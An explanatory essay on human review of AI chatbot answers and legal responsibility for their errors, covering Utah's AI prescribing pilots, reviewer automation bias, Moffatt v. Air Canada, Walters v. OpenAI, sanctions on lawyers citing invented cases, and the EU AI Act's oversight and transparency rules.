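Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can give false assurance. People often can't do the checking the policies expect of them, yet their presence makes a faulty system seem acceptable.

Review can leave patients worse off if a company relies on it too much. Suppose a company would release a chatbot without review only if at most 4% of its answers were wrong. With a doctor checking the answers, the company releases one that is wrong 10% of the time. If the doctor catches half of the mistakes, 5% of the answers that reach patients are wrong.

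A doctor's name on a prescription can give the same false assurance. Every prescription in Utah's refill pilots has a doctor's name on it, but after the first phase the doctor may have approved only the protocol the AI follows, not the individual refill. A patient who sees the name could easily assume that the doctor looked at the case.

The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". But continuous review isn't necessarily careful. A doctor who has approved 300 correct prescriptions in a row may barely read the next one, and a thorough audit of 30 could reveal more about the AI than a quick look at all 300. But the audit can't stop mistakes in the other 270 from going out, so it is a better substitute for continuous review when mistakes are easy to reverse.

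Green's argument is a good reason to test reviewers, but not to get rid of them. A doctor who catches a third of the dangerous answers still protects some patients, as long as nobody treats her approval as proof that an answer is safe.

### What reviewers need

**Time** is the easiest requirement to measure. A doctor who must approve 60 prescriptions an hour has one minute for each, which is too little to read a conversation, open the patient's record and check for drug interactions. Even with g-AMIE's organized notes, reviewers found the review demanding.

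Reviewers also need **information that didn't come through the chatbot**. According to minutes from the State of Utah, Dr. Smith of the licensing board pointed out that an AI's interpretation is only as good as the information it receives. The same is true of a doctor who reads only the AI's summary. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make access to patients' health records a condition of the Doctronic pilot, and the state's slides list better requirements for records among the planned improvements. A pharmacist is another useful check, since she may know about drugs the patient forgot to mention.

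A reviewer must have the authority to reject an answer and seek more information. The doctors in the g-AMIE trial complained that they couldn't contact patients directly or escalate cases as flexibly as they wanted. A reviewer who can only approve or reject a draft may approve a doubtful one rather than leave the patient with nothing. Reviewers must also be able to reject drafts without losing pay or falling behind a quota.

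Finally, reviewers need feedback on the errors they missed. Agreement rates can't provide this because they show only how often a reviewer agreed with the AI. A company could mix in invented cases with known mistakes and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they overlooked. Suppose a doctor catches 12 of 20 planted mistakes (60%) and wrongly rejects 10 of 200 sound prescriptions (5%). Her d′ would be about 1.9.

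These results could also help decide when to loosen review. A company might have to show that its reviewers catch most planted mistakes, that the AI makes few real ones with each group of drugs, and that patients do well afterwards. It would have to show all this again if it changed the AI substantially. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that a system's maker may be able to change it without the same scrutiny once it has been accepted, a problem she calls "scope creep". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires written approval from all parties for changes to Nolla's safety protocol.

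### Compared with no advice at all

When review is required, some people get no answer because no doctor is free. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told KSL that the state has a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets may be safer with a refill from an AI than with none, though the state doesn't yet have robust evidence that the Doctronic pilot benefits patients.

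Suppose ten people need advice and a doctor has one hour. The AI's answers are wrong 10% of the time, and the doctor can review five of them and correct half of the mistakes:

| Choice | Right answers | Wrong answers | People with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send all ten without review | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Send only the five that the doctor reviews | 4.75 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Send none | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The best choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. If a wrong answer does less than about 5.7 times as much harm as a right one does good, sending all ten is best. Between 5.7 and 19 times, sending only the reviewed answers is best. Above 19 times, even the reviewed answers do more harm than good, so people are better off with no answer.

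Acne treatment probably belongs in the first group, because the wrong cream may irritate the skin but the right one can spare someone months of waiting. For the man on warfarin, suppose relief for his knee is worth $20 and bad advice costs him an average of $500, as in the earlier example. The harm is 25 times the benefit, so he would be better off with no answer than with this AI's answer, even after the doctor reviews it. If the doctor caught 90% of the mistakes instead of half, the limit would rise from 19 times to 99, and the reviewed answer would be worth having.

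## Who is responsible for a wrong answer that nobody reviewed?

If a doctor approves a dangerous prescription, the patient knows whom to hold responsible, but nobody approved the chatbot's answers about the passport and the ibuprofen. If the woman loses her $1,500 trip or the man has a serious bleed, the developer of the model, the organization that offers the chatbot to the public (the *deployer*), or the user could be responsible. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, while an airline may deploy a chatbot that runs on another company's model.

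| Candidate | What it can do about errors | Argument against holding it responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the model and correct a fault for every user at once | It can't foresee every question |
| Deployer | Compare answers with its own rules, limit the topics, provide staff | It may be unable to inspect or change the model |
| User | Check the answer before acting, and supply facts that only she knows | She often can't tell that anything is wrong |

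The argument for holding the user responsible is that she is the last person who can stop the mistake and usually knows best how it would harm her. But lay users accepted most of the wrong answers in the experiments, so holding them responsible for every mistake would assume an ability most of them don't have. Courts have reached different results depending on who read the answer and what that person knew.

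### The refund that Air Canada's chatbot promised

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small claims decision from British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued.

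The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page that contradicted it by stating that Air Canada did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars, and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

To win, Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation. This meant showing that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made a false or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

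Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that Air Canada hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. In effect, he asked whether Moffatt had reason to doubt the answer rather than whether Moffatt could have discovered the mistake. That standard is realistic because most people in the experiment with source links never opened one. Moffatt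 had also phoned the airline that day to ask about the size of the discount, and there was no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule.

Rivers awarded $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages are $20 too low because he totalled the two fares Moffatt had paid as $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36 and overstated one of the reduced fares by $10.

The decision leaves several questions open. Air Canada said its contract terms also protected it but never produced them, so Rivers didn't have to decide whether a well-written disclaimer would have protected the airline. The duty of care came from the relationship between a business and its customer, so it may not extend to someone using a free general chatbot. The case also didn't concern the chatbot's developer. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have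 used a language model.

If the woman with the passport had asked an airline's chatbot, she could use much of this reasoning. The airline would probably reply that another country sets the entry rule and that she should have asked the embassy. If she had asked ChatGPT, its notice to check important information would make her case even harder.

### A journalist who didn't believe ChatGPT

The American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist, Fred Riehl, a false summary of a lawsuit. According to the summary, the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun rights foundation. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the May 2025 ruling at length. (He is not the philosopher who wrote *Experts*.)

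Judge Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts" without trying to verify it. Riehl had seen OpenAI's disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. He had also received warnings from ChatGPT that it couldn't open the link he gave it and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed, according to an article from AEI, an American think tank. Riehl was on the foundation's board, and within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false.

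Walters also failed to show that OpenAI had been negligent. His lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that "makes up random false statements about others", the ABA Journal reports. Cason replied that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and had not challenged OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. Walters also admitted he had suffered no actual damages.

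In its defense, OpenAI (2023) blamed Riehl, who it said had intentionally misused ChatGPT "over OpenAI's repeated warnings". It is fair to expect someone with Riehl's knowledge to doubt such an answer, but much less fair to expect it of the man on warfarin, even if he had seen the same disclaimer. In the trials, ChatGPT's standing notice had no measurable effect on what people accepted. Cason had much more than a notice to go on, but a court that treated the notice alone as enough to alert a lay user would overestimate its effect.

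The case is also a poor guide to claims by users, because Walters never relied on ChatGPT and objected only to what it had told someone else. If Riehl had believed the accusation and been harmed by acting on it, the court would have had to answer a different question.

Eric Goldman thinks the case was too weak to teach much, but he points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, similar lawsuits are unlikely to succeed. He adds that if courts judge negligence by industry practice, OpenAI will nearly always meet the standard because it largely sets that practice, while smaller companies may not be able to afford the same precautions.

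A company can also undermine its own disclaimer by advertising its chatbot as reliable. Blanchard and colleagues cite the case of DoNotPay, which marketed its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence. It paid $193,000 under a January 2025 order from the US Federal Trade Commission.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts have been much stricter with lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal court imposed sanctions over citations that AI had fabricated. In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), a lawyer used citations invented by ChatGPT in a child custody dispute, and a British Columbia court ordered her to pay costs and audit all her files. In *Ko v. Li* (2025), an Ontario judge ordered a lawyer to explain why she should not be held in contempt. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that courts treat such citations as a professional's failure to verify, not as a tool's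 excusable error.

A lawyer has the training and databases to check whether a case exists. Her client pays her partly to do this, and the opponent and the court also depend on it. When she signs a court filing, she presents its contents as her own work. A lay user usually gives no one such an assurance, and mostly risks her own money or health.

The duty depends on a person's role, not their general education. A surgeon has this duty when he uses a chatbot to choose a patient's dose, but not when he asks one about his own lease.

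Checking is also well worth a lawyer's time. If each of ten citations has a 5% chance of being invented, and the errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one is invented is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Looking up all ten at two minutes each takes 20 minutes. (Reading the cases to see whether they support the argument takes longer.)

Even so, the threat of sanctions hasn't stopped hallucinated legal material. A public database listed 1,434 cases worldwide by May 14, 2026. The count isn't an error rate, and it leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed. But lawyers have opponents with the skill and motive to look up their citations, while nobody is checking the answer about ibuprofen for mistakes.

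| | Moffatt | Walters | Lawyers' filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who read the wrong answer | A customer | A journalist | A lawyer |
| Reason to doubt it | None that the tribunal accepted | Several warnings, and his own knowledge | Professional duty to check |
| Who could be harmed | The customer | The radio host | The client, the opponent and the court |
| Who was held responsible | The airline | Nobody | The lawyer |

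### Who can prevent the mistake most cheaply?

One way to assign responsibility is to put it on whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose 5,000 people ask an airline's chatbot how long their passports must be valid to enter a particular country, and most of them get an outdated rule. Since none of them knows which answers are wrong, all 5,000 would have to check. If each check took ten minutes and their time were worth $12 an hour, that would cost $10,000. An employee could look up the rule and correct the chatbot's source in an hour or two.

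The airline is therefore the best candidate for responsibility when the question is a common one about travel, especially if it concerns the airline's own refunds. A developer is better placed to correct faults that appear in many companies' chatbots, such as inventing references. Users are better placed to supply facts about themselves, but a patient may not know that her diabetes matters, so a developer can prevent some errors by having the model ask about it.

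This doesn't mean companies should pay for every mistake. Suppose the average answer about tax is worth $5 to the user, mistakes cost users an average of 20 cents per answer, and the company earns one cent. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would lose 19 cents an answer and might stop answering, although users gain $4.80 from each one. Cason similarly worried that Walters's argument would make it impossible to operate a language model without liability for any mistaken output, however much care the developer took.

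Sometimes a refusal would be better. The man on warfarin could lose far more from a wrong answer than he would gain from a right one, so a company that had to pay for his losses would have good reason to send him to a pharmacist instead.

A negligence rule avoids some of these problems by making a company pay only if it didn't take reasonable care. But it is hard to prove what reasonable care would have been, as Walters found. One practical test is whether the company looked for the fault in the obvious way. For drug advice, this could mean having a pharmacist read a few dozen conversations about combining drugs. A company that never arranged such a check, or found the fault and didn't fix it, would have a much weaker defense than one that looked carefully and missed a rare error.

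### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems before anyone is harmed. The most relevant provisions here are Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Article 50, which requires chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. These overseers act for the organization using the system, so the article doesn't make the lay user an overseer. It also doesn't require anyone to approve each answer before the user sees it.

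*High-risk* is a legal category that depends largely on a system's purpose. It includes AI for employment, education, credit and law enforcement, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Asking a general chatbot about a drug doesn't normally make the chatbot high-risk.

An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed these duties. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The duty to inform people about AI has applied since August 2, 2026.

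| Kind of chatbot | Must people know it is AI? | Does Article 14 require human oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answering general questions | Yes | No |
| An airline's AI chatbot answering questions about refunds | Yes | No |
| A chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants | Yes | Yes, from December 2, 2027 |
| A chatbot that is a high-risk medical device for patients | Yes | Yes, from August 2, 2028 |

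The table shows the usual position, but details can change it. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude simple automated replies that don't use AI. If Air Canada's chatbot followed fixed rules, it might not have needed a notice.

The guidelines also exclude replies that a person has properly reviewed and sent, such as a doctor's edited message to a patient. A reply isn't excluded just because someone could have stepped in.

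An exception applies when it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI, but the Commission interprets it narrowly. Providers can't rely on it for a chatbot open to the general public if users may include children, older people or others for whom this is less obvious.

The company that offers the system under its own name has to make sure people are informed. An airline that commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own brand can therefore have this duty. Under the July amendment, the European Union's AI Office is generally the sole supervisor when one company makes both the model and the chatbot, as with ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most other chatbots. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

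These fines apply when a company omits the notice, not when its chatbot gives a wrong answer. A company could comply with Article 50 and still give every traveler the wrong passport rule. Other laws, including consumer protection law, continue to apply, so a notice doesn't by itself settle who must pay for the mistake.

Article 14 also has a gap. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and that its focus on providers means it doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. For example, a provider can explain automation bias to a reviewer, but the reviewer's employer decides how much time she has for each case.

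### Does it help to know that the speaker is an AI?

According to the Commission's guidelines, the purposes of the notice include avoiding overreliance and helping people calibrate their trust. The notice can do this for someone who thinks she is chatting with an airline employee. Once she learns that she is talking to a chatbot, she may remember that chatbots often give outdated rules, or she may ask to speak to a person.

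Most of the users discussed so far already knew they were dealing with a chatbot, so a notice saying so would have told them nothing new. Moffatt's case proceeded on the basis that no employee had written the reply, and Riehl knew he was using ChatGPT. The woman with the passport and the man on warfarin had chosen to ask a chatbot.

This notice, like the standing one about mistakes, doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, so it may make users more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors.

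The notice could even increase some people's trust. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it, because they were more likely to see it as magical. The research did not measure whether people accepted wrong answers, so the effect on error detection is unknown.

The Commission recognizes that people stop noticing banners. One clear notice at the start will usually be enough, but the guidelines call for reminders in riskier settings, including health, legal and financial advice. Reminders make sense there, but telling users again that they are talking to an AI doesn't help them judge its answers. An airline could add that entry rules change and link to the embassy's page. That would give the woman with the passport a reason to check the rules and a place to do it, but Article 50 doesn't require it.
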